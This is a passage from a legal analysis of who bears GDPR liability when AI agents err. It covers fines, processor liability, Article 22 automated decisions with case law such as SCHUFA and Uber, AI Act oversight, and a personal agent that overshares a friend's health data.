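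Fines under Article 83 follow different rules because their purpose is to punish. The maximum for breaking the rules on design, security or processors is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the principles in Article 5 is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. The UK uses the same percentages, but its fixed amounts are £8.7 million and £17.5 million. An insurer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €40 million for poor security, though most fines are far lower.

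*Deutsche Wohnen* is about whether a regulator has to find a guilty individual before it can fine a company. Deutsche Wohnen is a property company whose group had about 163,000 homes. Berlin's data protection authority found that the group kept tenants' documents, including tax and health insurance data, in an archive with no way of regularly deleting what it no longer needed. In 2019 the authority fined the company about €14.4 million and imposed 15 smaller fines over individual tenants' data. A Berlin court ended the case because it read German law as allowing a fine only where an identified manager or representative had committed the offence.

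The Court of Justice rejected that condition. A company is liable for infringements by its directors and managers, and by anyone else acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. The regulator can fine the company directly without attributing the infringement to an identified person, even if management took no action and did not know about the infringement.

The Court ruled for the company on another point, rejecting several governments' argument that member states could allow fines without fault. A regulator must establish that the controller broke the rules intentionally or negligently. This condition is met when the controller could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR.

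These two rulings make a named reviewer much less useful to an organisation facing a fine. The regulator can fine the company without identifying the reviewer, and the reviewer's carelessness does not excuse the company. The number of reviewers and their training matter because Article 83(2) requires the regulator to consider the organisation's technical and organisational measures when it decides on a fine. Giving reviewers enough time to check can reduce the fine or help show that the insurer was not negligent.

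The same rules apply when a processor makes the mistake. In Case C-683/21 the Court held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, if the controller was at fault. It excluded cases in which the processor acted for its own purposes, processed the data in a way incompatible with the controller's framework or detailed arrangements, or acted in a way the controller could not reasonably be thought to have agreed to. In those cases Article 28(10) treats the processor as the controller of that processing.

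The table shows how this divides the work and the liability in the insurer's case.

| GDPR article | Work the insurer can give to staff or a supplier | What the insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) and 24: accountability | Test the agent, keep records, write the checking policy | Being able to show that its measures work |
| 25: design | Limit the agent's access, build the address rule | The choice of agent, autonomy level and safeguards |
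| 32: security | Approve letters, watch the logs, manage permissions | Security that matches the risk |
| 29 and 32(4): instructions | Follow instructions, train and supervise colleagues | Taking steps to ensure that staff follow them |
| 28: processors | Run the agent, report errors, assist with audits | Choosing a suitable supplier and checking on it |
| 82: compensation | Collect evidence, deal with the claimant | Liability to the claimant, unless it proves the exemption |
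| 83: fines | Answer the regulator's questions | Any fine for its own infringement |

### Blaming a disobedient agent

An organisation that cannot blame an employee may try to blame the agent. Suppose the insurer had instructed its agent to write only to the address in the policy record, and the agent sent the medical file elsewhere. A controller is not fined when a processor acts against the controller's arrangements, so the insurer could argue that the same rule should apply when an agent acts against its instructions.

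The GDPR defines a processor as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body, where "agency" means an organisation. The insurer's AI agent is none of these. The AEPD treats agents as a means of processing, and the controller is whoever determines the means. On this view, the agent's failure to follow instructions is a fault in something the insurer chose and configured. The exception also works only because the processor becomes the controller, which gives the injured person someone else to sue. Nobody could sue the agent, so extending the exception to it would leave the injured person with no one responsible for that step.

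This is an inference from the definitions and the purpose of the exception, because none of these judgments involves an AI agent. In *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, the law professor Elspeth Guild (2024) goes further and presents the Lithuanian case as the Court's first ruling on responsibility for AI tools, though she acknowledges that the judgment never mentions artificial intelligence. Her reading is generous, since the case concerned an app that asked people questions. Still, the Court's rule about software that an organisation commissions for its own purposes does not depend on how the software works, so it should cover an agent too.

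The insurer has a better argument if the supplier runs the agent as a service, because the supplier, as a legal person, can be a processor. The contract might require the supplier to use only addresses in the policy record. If the agent uses any other address, the insurer can argue that the processing was incompatible with the detailed arrangements it had set.

Nearly every processing contract forbids unlawful disclosure, so if that argument covered every mistake, almost any unlawful disclosure by a processor would release the controller, and little would remain of the rule that controllers answer for their processors. The exception makes more sense for a supplier that goes beyond the job it was given, for instance by using medical files to train its own models. An agent that sends a claims letter to the wrong person is doing the insurer's job badly. The insurer's reviewer also approved the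 letter, which makes it harder to say that the insurer never agreed to send it.

An agent's unpredictability can still help a controller avoid a fine. A fine requires negligence, and an organisation that tested its agent properly may not be negligent when the agent does something nobody had seen before. A misdirected letter is unlikely to count as unforeseen. The AEPD has warned since February 2026 that letting an agent send information by email or file transfer can compromise the confidentiality of personal data, and it wants controllers to plan for that risk.

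### An employee who acts for private ends

Organisations have a stronger defence when an employee acted outside their duties and on their own account. Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) describes this as the most a controller can still argue after *juris*. It relies on *Deutsche Wohnen*, which makes companies liable for people acting in the course of the business and on its behalf. The court did not deal with this question in *juris*, since whoever sent the leaflets was presumably doing the company's marketing.

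If a reviewer gets the agent to find her former husband's medical claims and send them to her, there is a good case for treating her as the controller of that search, because she has her own purpose. But the insurer must still secure the files. If any reviewer could make the agent open any file without giving a reason or triggering an alert, her former husband can argue that poor security made the search possible. Under *juris*, the insurer would have to prove that poor security was not the cause.

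A British case shows that the defence can succeed. In 2014, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, who resented a disciplinary warning, put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable (liable for an employee's wrong without fault of its own) because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. The trial judge had already found that the company's own security failings did not cause the leak. The events predate the GDPR, but they show how narrow the defence is. The employee had set out to harm his employer, and the employer's largely sound safeguards helped its case.

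It does not cover the reviewer who approved the misdirected letter, because he was working through the queue the insurer gave him at the speed the insurer required.

### When the supplier was at fault

A controller may be able to prove that the error began with its supplier. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports such a case, which the German Federal Court of Justice considered on 11 November 2025. A music streaming service ended its contract with a processor in December 2019. The day before the contract ended, the processor emailed that it would delete the data the next day, but it moved them to a test environment instead. The data later leaked, and hackers offered them for sale from November 2022. The streaming service did not get confirmation of the deletion until February 2023.

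The court held the streaming service responsible towards its users, even though the leak happened at the processor and after the contract had ended. The service had been at least slightly negligent, because it relied on an email announcing a deletion and never checked that the data had been deleted. The court called the controller the "Herr der Verarbeitung", or master of the processing, and sent the case back to the lower court.

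Clyde & Co, which advises companies on such claims, rejects most of the ruling. Its best objection is that, under the Court of Justice's case law, a controller is liable for a criminal attack only if its own failure to comply with the GDPR made the attack possible. Clyde & Co thinks the German court should therefore have examined the processor's security against attackers, instead of stopping at the missing confirmation. But the data would not have been there to steal if the service had made sure it was deleted. That connection seems close enough, though other courts may disagree.

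A supplier's fault matters more after the claimant has been paid. Under Article 82(4) of the GDPR, each controller or processor responsible for the same damage is liable for all of it, so the claimant can collect the full sum from any of them. Article 82(5) then lets the one who paid recover the others' shares. It covers only other controllers and processors involved in the same processing, so it gives no right to recover anything from an employee.

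### The misdirected medical file

The insurer is the controller of the claims files, and its agent sent one of them to a stranger after a reviewer approved the letter. The claimant has to prove an infringement, damage, and a link between them.

In January 2024, the Court of Justice held that an employee's error is not enough in itself to show that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate. In that case, *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (Weekly Law Reports, 2024), an employee of a German electronics store had given a customer's contract documents to another person who had pushed into the queue. Taylor Wessing adds that such an error may still be a sign of inadequate measures. The controller then has to produce evidence of the measures it had in place.

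The insurer could offer a policy and a log as evidence, but the log would show a reviewer approving 600 cases a day. The claimant's lawyer would ask why the reviewer's screen did not show the address in the policy record, and why no software compared that address with the one on the letter. Under *juris*, replying that the reviewer should have noticed would not help the insurer. It would have to prove that its own failings played no part in the disclosure, which would be hard because an address check would probably have stopped the letter.

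A more careful insurer might win. Suppose it had tested the agent on old claims, installed the address check, sampled letters at random and given reviewers six minutes for each case, but a clerk at the claimant's clinic then typed the wrong address into a form and the policy record changed to match. The insurer could argue that its measures were appropriate and that something else caused the damage. The law sensibly lets it defend itself with the same measures that reduce the number of wrong letters.

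The claimant must also show damage. In the electronics store case, staff got the documents back within about half an hour, and there was no evidence that the other person had read them. The Court ruled that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse gives no right to damages, as National Law Review's *Compensation under GDPR only damage actually incurred* explains. If the stranger returned the medical file unopened, the insurer might owe the claimant nothing under Article 82.

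The claimant is in a better position if the stranger read her medical file. In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), a bank employee had sent a message meant for a job applicant to someone who knew him. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that fear or annoyance caused by such a disclosure can be damage if the person demonstrates the feelings and their negative consequences. The claimant could describe how she feels about a stranger knowing her diagnosis, and what she has done because of it. The German Federal Court of Justice goes further and treats the loss of control over data as damage in itself, which Clyde & Co considers a misreading of the Court of Justice. Where loss of control is the only damage, awards in Germany are small. Clyde & Co mentions €100, though the award should be higher for a medical file than for an email address.

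Suppose the court awards her €3,000. The insurer pays her the whole amount and can then seek a contribution from the supplier. The supplier's liability depends on its role and on what it did wrong. If it ran the agent as a processor and knew from other customers that the agent sometimes took addresses from attachments, it may have broken its own duty of security. If a court put its share at a third, the insurer could recover €1,000. The claimant could also have sued the supplier for the full €3,000, and the supplier would then have had to recover the insurer's share from the insurer.

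A supplier that only sold software the insurer runs on its own computers processed none of the files, so it is neither a controller nor a processor. The insurer therefore cannot recover anything from it under Article 82(5) and has to rely on the contract. Such contracts often make the customer solely responsible for supervising the agent and cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. The insurer can negotiate better terms, including an indemnity that makes the supplier bear the cost of claims like this one, but the insurer still has to pay the claimant, even if the supplier goes bankrupt before reimbursing it.

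The regulator may also act, whether or not the claimant sues. It would have to show that the insurer was at least negligent, and the insurer's staffing figures would help it do that. It would not have to decide whether the reviewer, the claims manager or the programmer was most at fault. Article 82(5) covers only compensation, so the insurer cannot use it to recover part of a fine from the supplier. Whether it can do so under an indemnity clause depends on national law, and some legal systems are reluctant to let a company pass on a punishment.

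The insurer could still try to recover the €3,000 from the reviewer under employment law, which varies by country. German labour courts make employees pay nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually everything for gross negligence or deliberate harm. An employment contract cannot make these rules worse for the employee, so a clause making the reviewer liable for all of the agent's errors would not work there. English law has let employers recover from careless employees since *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), though they rarely do. In either country the insurer would first have to show that the reviewer was careless in the 42 seconds it gave him.

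## Whether a human sign-off changes the legal position

The insurer is still liable for a bad letter that a reviewer approved, but the approval may affect whether the insurer was allowed to reach the decision that way. The GDPR's stricter rules for fully automated decisions do not apply when a person makes the decision with a machine's help. An organisation therefore has a reason to add a human approver to an automated process even if it doubts she will catch many mistakes.

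Suppose a claimant had a knee operation, and his claim was wrongly refused because the agent misread his surgeon's letter and concluded that the injury was older than the policy. A reviewer approved the refusal along with 599 other cases that day. The insurer will say that the reviewer made the decision, and the claimant will say that the agent did.

### What Article 22 allows

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it. Refusing the claim has a legal effect because it denies the claimant money due under his contract. The Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition, so it protects him even if he never objects.

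A controller may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The controller must also tell people that the decision is automated, and explain the logic and the likely consequences.

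Medical claims are harder to automate because they involve health data. Article 22(4) allows solely automated decisions based on special category data only with explicit consent, or where a law permits the use of the data for reasons of substantial public interest. The insurer's contract with the claimant is not enough.

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers use health data to decide claims automatically if they grant the request. They may also do so when applying binding rules on what treatments cost, provided that a claimant who gets less than requested can have a person review the decision. A dispute about when a knee injury began fits neither exception. Relying on consent is also difficult, because claimants must be free to refuse it, and the insurer would need staff to decide the claims of those who did.

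If the reviewer really makes the decision, the insurer avoids all these conditions, though the rest of the GDPR still applies. If she does not, the insurer has probably broken Article 22, which carries the higher of the GDPR's two maximum fines. It has probably also failed to tell claimants about the automated decision, because it did not think it was making one.

### More than a token gesture

According to the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), a controller cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. If an employee routinely applies what the machine produces and has no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Review has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Controllers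 should also record in their impact assessment how far people are involved, and at what stage.

The guidelines are mainly about how the review is arranged, such as who reviews, with what powers and what data. An organisation can settle this in advance, so its legal position is more predictable than it would be if everything depended on how closely somebody read a file. One tired or unusually careful reviewer does not change whether the process counts as automated.

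The guidelines give no figure for how often a reviewer should disagree with the machine, and any figure would be misleading. If the insurer's agent gets 2% of cases wrong, a perfect reviewer would overturn only 2% of its decisions, while the five reviewers who skim everything overturn about 0.3%. Both rates look like near-total agreement, so the insurer can't distinguish careful review from skimming by these rates unless it has measured the agent's error rate separately.

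### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

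The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in Case C-634/21 that SCHUFA's credit scoring is itself a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a calculation. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

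The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would say it had made no decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A bank employee could in principle have granted the loan despite a poor score, but the score still fell under Article 22. The insurer's position looks worse than a bank's because its agent decides the claim and drafts the refusal instead of only producing a score, and the reviewers let nearly all of its decisions through.

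The insurer still has arguments available after the ruling. The gap that worried the Court arises when two companies split the work, whereas the insurer runs the whole process and can be made to explain it. The Court also did not say how to distinguish a lender that follows a score blindly from one that checks it and usually agrees. The insurer could claim that its reviewers usually agree with the agent because the agent is usually right, but it would need evidence that they check its output.

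The ruling matters for suppliers too. A supplier that runs the claims agent on the insurer's instructions acts as a processor, so the decisions are the insurer's. But a company that calculates fraud scores from its own database and sells them to many insurers is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If insurers refuse nearly everyone with a bad score, the company may itself be making automated decisions about people it has never dealt with.

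### The Uber judgments

In SCHUFA the Court did not examine what the lender's staff did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to look more closely at the role of a company's staff, in a case brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal. Uber had ended their work through the app by deactivating their accounts, because its systems had linked the drivers to fraud.

Uber said that software only flagged suspicious behaviour. It said a specialist team then investigated, and at least two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. In 2021 the district court accepted this account and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

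The appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees had contributed. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. It had not spoken to the drivers before deciding, and its standardised messages did not explain what the drivers had done wrong. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions, and in October 2023 a district court ordered the company to pay €584,000 for failing to comply properly.

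Uber maintained that people had reviewed the cases, and they may well have, but it lost because it could not prove that the review was meaningful. Requiring two reviewers did not help Uber. The AEPD suggests double checking by different people for processes that greatly affect people's rights, but a second signature adds little if neither person has looked into the case.

The judgment binds only the parties, and other courts may ask for less proof. But the insurer has the same kind of evidence Uber had, a rule requiring staff approval and a log showing that staff gave it. It has not contacted the claimant with the knee injury either, though a telephone call would probably have revealed when he was injured.

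### Seven tests for the insurer's reviewer

The AEPD has published the most detailed list of what makes a review effective. It presents the items as things an organisation should consider, not as a legal test, and does not rank them. The table applies them to the reviewer who approved the refusal.

| What the reviewer needs | The reviewer who approved the refusal |
|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | She can reject the agent's decision. If she can only send it back to the agent, and cannot pay the claim herself, her authority is weak. |
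| Training to judge the decision and the system | She knows claims work, but not that this agent misreads dates in surgeons' letters. |
| Independence from pressure | Her manager measures how many cases she closes, and a rejection takes longer than an approval. |
| Diligence, especially against automation bias | After weeks of mostly correct refusals, she expects the next one to be correct. |
| Information about the case and the system | Her screen shows the letter. The surgeon's report is in a file that she has no time to open. |
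| Means to intervene in time | She sees the letter before it goes out, but nothing shows her how the agent dated the injury. |
| Time for each decision | She has 42 seconds. |

Authority is the only item the insurer clearly has a chance of meeting, and the one staff policies usually mention. Some of the others are easy to fix. A programmer could put the surgeon's report next to the letter and highlight the sentence the agent relied on, though a highlighted sentence can mislead a hurried reader too. The insurer could also stop counting closed cases.

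Giving a reviewer enough information is harder than it looks, because the AEPD includes facts that the automated decision left out. A reviewer who rereads only what the agent read may never learn, for example, that a claimant played football until the week of his injury, so she would need to be able to ask him.

Giving reviewers enough time is the expensive requirement, and the others depend on it. The AEPD wants reviewers to have enough time for every decision within their remit, so checking a sample is not enough for Article 22. If the five reviewers check 350 cases properly and the other 2,650 go out unread, the agent alone has decided those 2,650.

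### What a review that counts would cost

The insurer bought the agent to save handlers' time. A review thorough enough to take a case outside Article 22 uses up much of the time saved, because the reviewer has to do part of the handler's job. A quick approval takes less time, but the decision may still legally count as automated. For medical claims, such a decision would probably also be unlawful.

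The insurer can reduce this cost by treating refusals differently from payments. If the agent refuses 600 of the 3,000 claims a day, in whole or in part, nine reviewers could spend six minutes on each refusal. If reviewing a refusal properly takes as long as deciding a claim from scratch, about 14 minutes, the insurer would need 20 reviewers. That is four times the present team, but far fewer than the 100 handlers it would need without the agent.

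The agent could then pay the other 2,400 claims without a reviewer, and a mistaken payment would cost the insurer rather than a claimant. These would still be automated decisions based on health data, so the insurer would need either a law like Germany's or the claimants' explicit consent, which they are more likely to give if the agent can only approve claims.

The insurer could instead automate refusals openly where the law allows it, and rely on claimants to ask for a human review afterwards. This costs less because few people will ask. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), the American health research organisation KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers refused. If the insurer's claimants appealed as rarely, nearly all wrong refusals would stand. An honest notice and an easy way to complain might lead more people to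 appeal, but the claimants who most need a review may be too ill to ask for one.

A nominal approval is worse for claimants than open automation. Claimants who know that a machine refused their claim can demand an explanation and a human review, but those who receive a letter with an employee's name on it have no reason to think they can.

### The UK's new rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The statute now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful.

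The rules have loosened mainly for decisions that do not use special category data. An organisation no longer has to fit these decisions into one of the old exceptions and can usually rely on its legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British insurer could therefore let an agent refuse claims for lost luggage, and would have little reason to employ someone just to sign off the refusals.

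The UK has loosened its rules much less for medical claims. A significant automated decision based on health data still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest justification. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. British insurers can argue that they meet the public interest condition, because the Data Protection Act 2018 lists handling insurance claims among the purposes that can meet it. They would still have to show that automating the refusal was necessary, even though human handlers refused claims for a long time.

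Under the ICO's established guidance, the test is whether a person reviews the result before anyone applies it and has discretion to change it, or merely applies what the system decided. The regulator has been revising its guidance to fit the new articles. Spending 42 seconds on each case would be difficult to defend under the old or the new wording.

### The EU's proposed change

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have turned the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also have let a controller use the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision.

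That second change addresses uncertainty about what counts as "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, a controller cannot rely on the exception if it has a less intrusive way to achieve the same goal. But human involvement can also be impractical under the guidelines when there are too many cases, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications. The insurer could already try that argument for claims without health data.

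The member states have dropped part of the proposal. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise that appeared to remove the change to the structure of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a May 2026 version specified that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions.

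The change to the contract exception survived at least in a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of a law. The recital appears in the draft mandate of 22 June in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It states that a controller is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive.

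The package has critics on both sides. The campaign group Liberties fears that the change to Article 22 would lead to more intensive use of automated decisions, and cites the Dutch welfare scandal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues for more reform and objects that much of the Commission's GDPR proposal has moved into recitals, which can influence how courts read a law but do not bind them as its articles do.

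The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft. Until the two sides agree, Article 22 applies as it stands.

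Even the Commission's version would have done little to help the insurer automate medical claims, because it rewrote only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and left the restriction on health data in place. For other claims, the change would make it easier to automate openly. The insurer would then have less reason to disguise an automated decision with a human signature, and claimants would get the safeguards they lose in a sham review. But more claimants would have to request human review instead of getting it from the start.

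### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act separately regulates human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

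Both duties fall on organisations. An insurer that appointed an untrained reviewer to oversee a high-risk system would itself breach Article 26, no matter how carelessly she worked. The Act does not make her liable for the system's output.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex. The list includes credit scoring and the management of workers, so it would normally cover systems like SCHUFA's and Uber's. For private health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing but does not mention claims, so the insurer's agent is probably not high-risk unless it also helps to set premiums. An agent that decided on healthcare benefits for a public authority would be high-risk.

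The Act gives suppliers a reason to add a human approver. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, for example by only preparing an assessment for somebody else. A supplier could point to an approver and argue that its agent only does preparatory work. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so many agents that assess customers or staff will not qualify.

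Complying with the AI Act would not settle whether Article 22 applies either. Oversight under the Act can mean watching how a system performs across thousands of cases, with the power to switch it off, while Article 22 is about whether a person had a meaningful part in the individual claimant's case. An employee who monitors a dashboard may provide the oversight the Act requires without having any part in individual refusals.

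### Actions too small for Article 22

Most of the agent's 30,000 actions a day fall outside Article 22, because tasks like looking up a policy number or drafting a reminder involve no decision about a person. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries matching their declared interests. That agent processes personal data but makes no automated decision within the meaning of the article.

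An action with no legal effect falls under Article 22 only if it affects the person about as seriously as one that has a legal effect. The AEPD, following the European guidelines, looks at whether the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect, or in extreme cases exclude people or discriminate against them. Asking a claimant to resend a blurred receipt does none of these things. Refusing a £20 claim, however, still denies a contractual right, so the insurer could not safely assume that Article 22 does not apply just because the sum is small.

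An action that falls outside Article 22 can still cause harm. Sending the medical file to the wrong address was a security failure rather than a decision about the claimant, so she has to rely on other parts of the GDPR. The AEPD recommends making some of an agent's actions reversible, but a disclosure cannot be reversed once a stranger has read the file.

Small actions can also add up to a significant effect. In a parallel case about drivers' access to their data, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's automated matching of drivers with passengers significantly affected drivers because their income depends on it, even though a single match is worth only a few euros. The insurer's agent might likewise mark a claim as possibly fraudulent and move it to a slower queue. A week's delay to a refund for spectacles is minor, but a three-month delay has much the same effect as a refusal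 if the claimant cannot have his operation until the insurer pays.

An agent can also make decisions of this kind without anyone having planned them. The AEPD warns that poor control over an agent's reasoning can lead to automated decisions that breach Article 22. For example, the agent might decide that it needs a second letter from the surgeon, send the request to an old address and leave the claim open until a reply arrives. No refusal reaches a reviewer, so she has nothing to approve or reject. A daily list of claims open for more than two weeks would show her the case.

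## When the user is a member of the public

Unlike the insurer's manager and reviewers, a private person has no organisation behind her that chose the agent and can pay for its mistakes. The ICO (2026) suggested in January that personal agents could soon pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances. The terms of service make the user responsible for whatever such an agent does.

Suppose Nora asks her agent to book a birthday dinner for six. She has connected it to her contacts, calendar and messages. The agent searches her messages for her guests' dietary restrictions and finds one from her friend Daniel, who told her in confidence that he has had a kidney transplant and takes drugs that weaken his immune system. It asks the restaurant not to serve Daniel raw fish, and includes his full name, his operation and his medication. Nora would have told the restaurant only that one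 guest can't eat raw fish.

### Nora and the household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a private individual who processes personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). The UK version has the same exemption. Under recital 18, the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial work. Its examples include letters, address books and social networking. A dinner with friends fits easily. Nora therefore needs no legal basis for using Daniel's data and owes him nothing under the GDPR, just as if she had told the restaurant by telephone. He might sue her under national privacy law, but few people would sue a friend over one email.

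The Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish put up web pages about her colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The Court held that this was health data, and that the exemption did not cover publishing it on the internet to an indefinite number of people. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that the exemption did not cover a man's home security camera that also filmed the public street, even though he wanted to protect his family.

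Nora could become a controller if her agent posted Daniel's story on a public fundraising page, or if she ran a catering business and the dinner was for clients. Either way, she would need a legal basis for using his health data. She might not notice the change, because she would be using the same agent with the same permissions.

### Whether the supplier is a controller

The exemption protects Nora but not the company whose agent she uses, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for personal or household activities. The recital doesn't specify which of the two a supplier is. Wired-Gov's *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI* notes that distinguishing controllers from processors may get harder when several companies are involved. Nora's agent may use one company's model inside another's app, with a third providing the email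 account.

*Guidelines 07/2020 on the Concepts of Controller and Processor* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, offers a workable test based on what each party decides. A controller decides the purpose of the processing and its "essential means", such as which data to use, whose data, for how long, and who receives it. A processor may decide technical details such as which software to use.

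Nora decided to use the agent to plan a dinner and chose which accounts to connect. The supplier decided that the agent would search every message to find one fact. It also decided how long the agent would keep what it found and whether the agent could copy a friend's medical history into an email to a stranger without asking. Nora may have been able to change some of this in the settings, but the supplier designed the settings and chose the defaults.

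The supplier can reply that it is like an email service, but the comparison fails for the part that harmed Daniel. A recital in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR replaced, said that when a service only transmits a message, the sender is normally the controller of the data in it. Here the agent also read the sender's other correspondence and decided what to put in the message.

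The processor label would also leave Nora as the only possible controller. Because she is exempt, nobody would then have to show that the use of Daniel's data was lawful. The Court of Justice would probably reject that outcome, since it has repeatedly interpreted "controller" broadly to protect people effectively, but it has not yet ruled on a personal agent.

The position is clearer when a supplier uses the data for itself. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several of these companies had planned to train their models on data that an agent or similar tool extracted from users' private messages. The commission told them that this would be "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and would breach the GDPR, and they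 have promised not to do it.

The Data Protection Commission also points out that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know that it can read their messages. It reminds individuals that they can opt out of AI training, but that does little for Daniel, because the setting for Nora's messages is in Nora's account. The statement covers only training, so it leaves open who is responsible for an email that the agent sends.

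### Nora's click and Daniel's data

When Nora connected her messages, she clicked a button to allow it. Suppliers sometimes describe this as consent, and for her own data it may be. Under the GDPR, consent must indicate the data subject's own wishes, so Nora cannot give it for Daniel. If her account contains messages from 200 other people, the supplier has consent from at most one of the 201 people whose data it holds.

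For most of those people, the supplier can instead rely on its own or Nora's legitimate interests, unless the interests of the people who wrote to her override them. Storing a friend's telephone number so that an agent can send him an invitation should pass that test. A controller that gets data indirectly must also inform the people concerned, but Article 14 excuses it where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as informing everyone in a user's inbox often would.

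Legitimate interests are not enough for health data, because Article 9 forbids the use of special category data unless one of its exceptions applies. The obvious exception is explicit consent, which only Daniel can give. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will work well with agents, even when the data is the user's own, unless the user has a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that works adequately without sensitive data.

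Read strictly, this prohibition makes it almost impossible to lawfully run a personal agent with access to an inbox, because nearly every inbox contains information about someone's health. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that when a company collects a set of data in one go and cannot separate the sensitive items, the prohibition covers the whole set if any item is sensitive. But a strict reading would also seem to outlaw searching one's own email on a provider's servers, which no regulator appears to want.

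In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the Court took a more moderate position on search engines. The ban applies to them too, but only within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, so they have to act when someone asks them to remove a link. A court could similarly distinguish between an agent that reads Daniel's message while looking for a date, which is hard to avoid, and one that sends his diagnosis to a restaurant, which the supplier could easily prevent.

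The EU may change the rule. The member states' position on the Digital Omnibus includes safeguards for a new exception for sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The European Commission's original 2025 proposal would have required companies to keep sensitive data out where they could, and to keep any they could not remove without disproportionate effort out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. On those terms, the supplier might be allowed to hold Daniel's message, but the email to the restaurant would still be unlawful.

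### Russmedia and content that users post

The Court of Justice's most recent major ruling on data that one private person supplies about another is *Russmedia* (C-492/23), from 2 December 2025. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian classifieds website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

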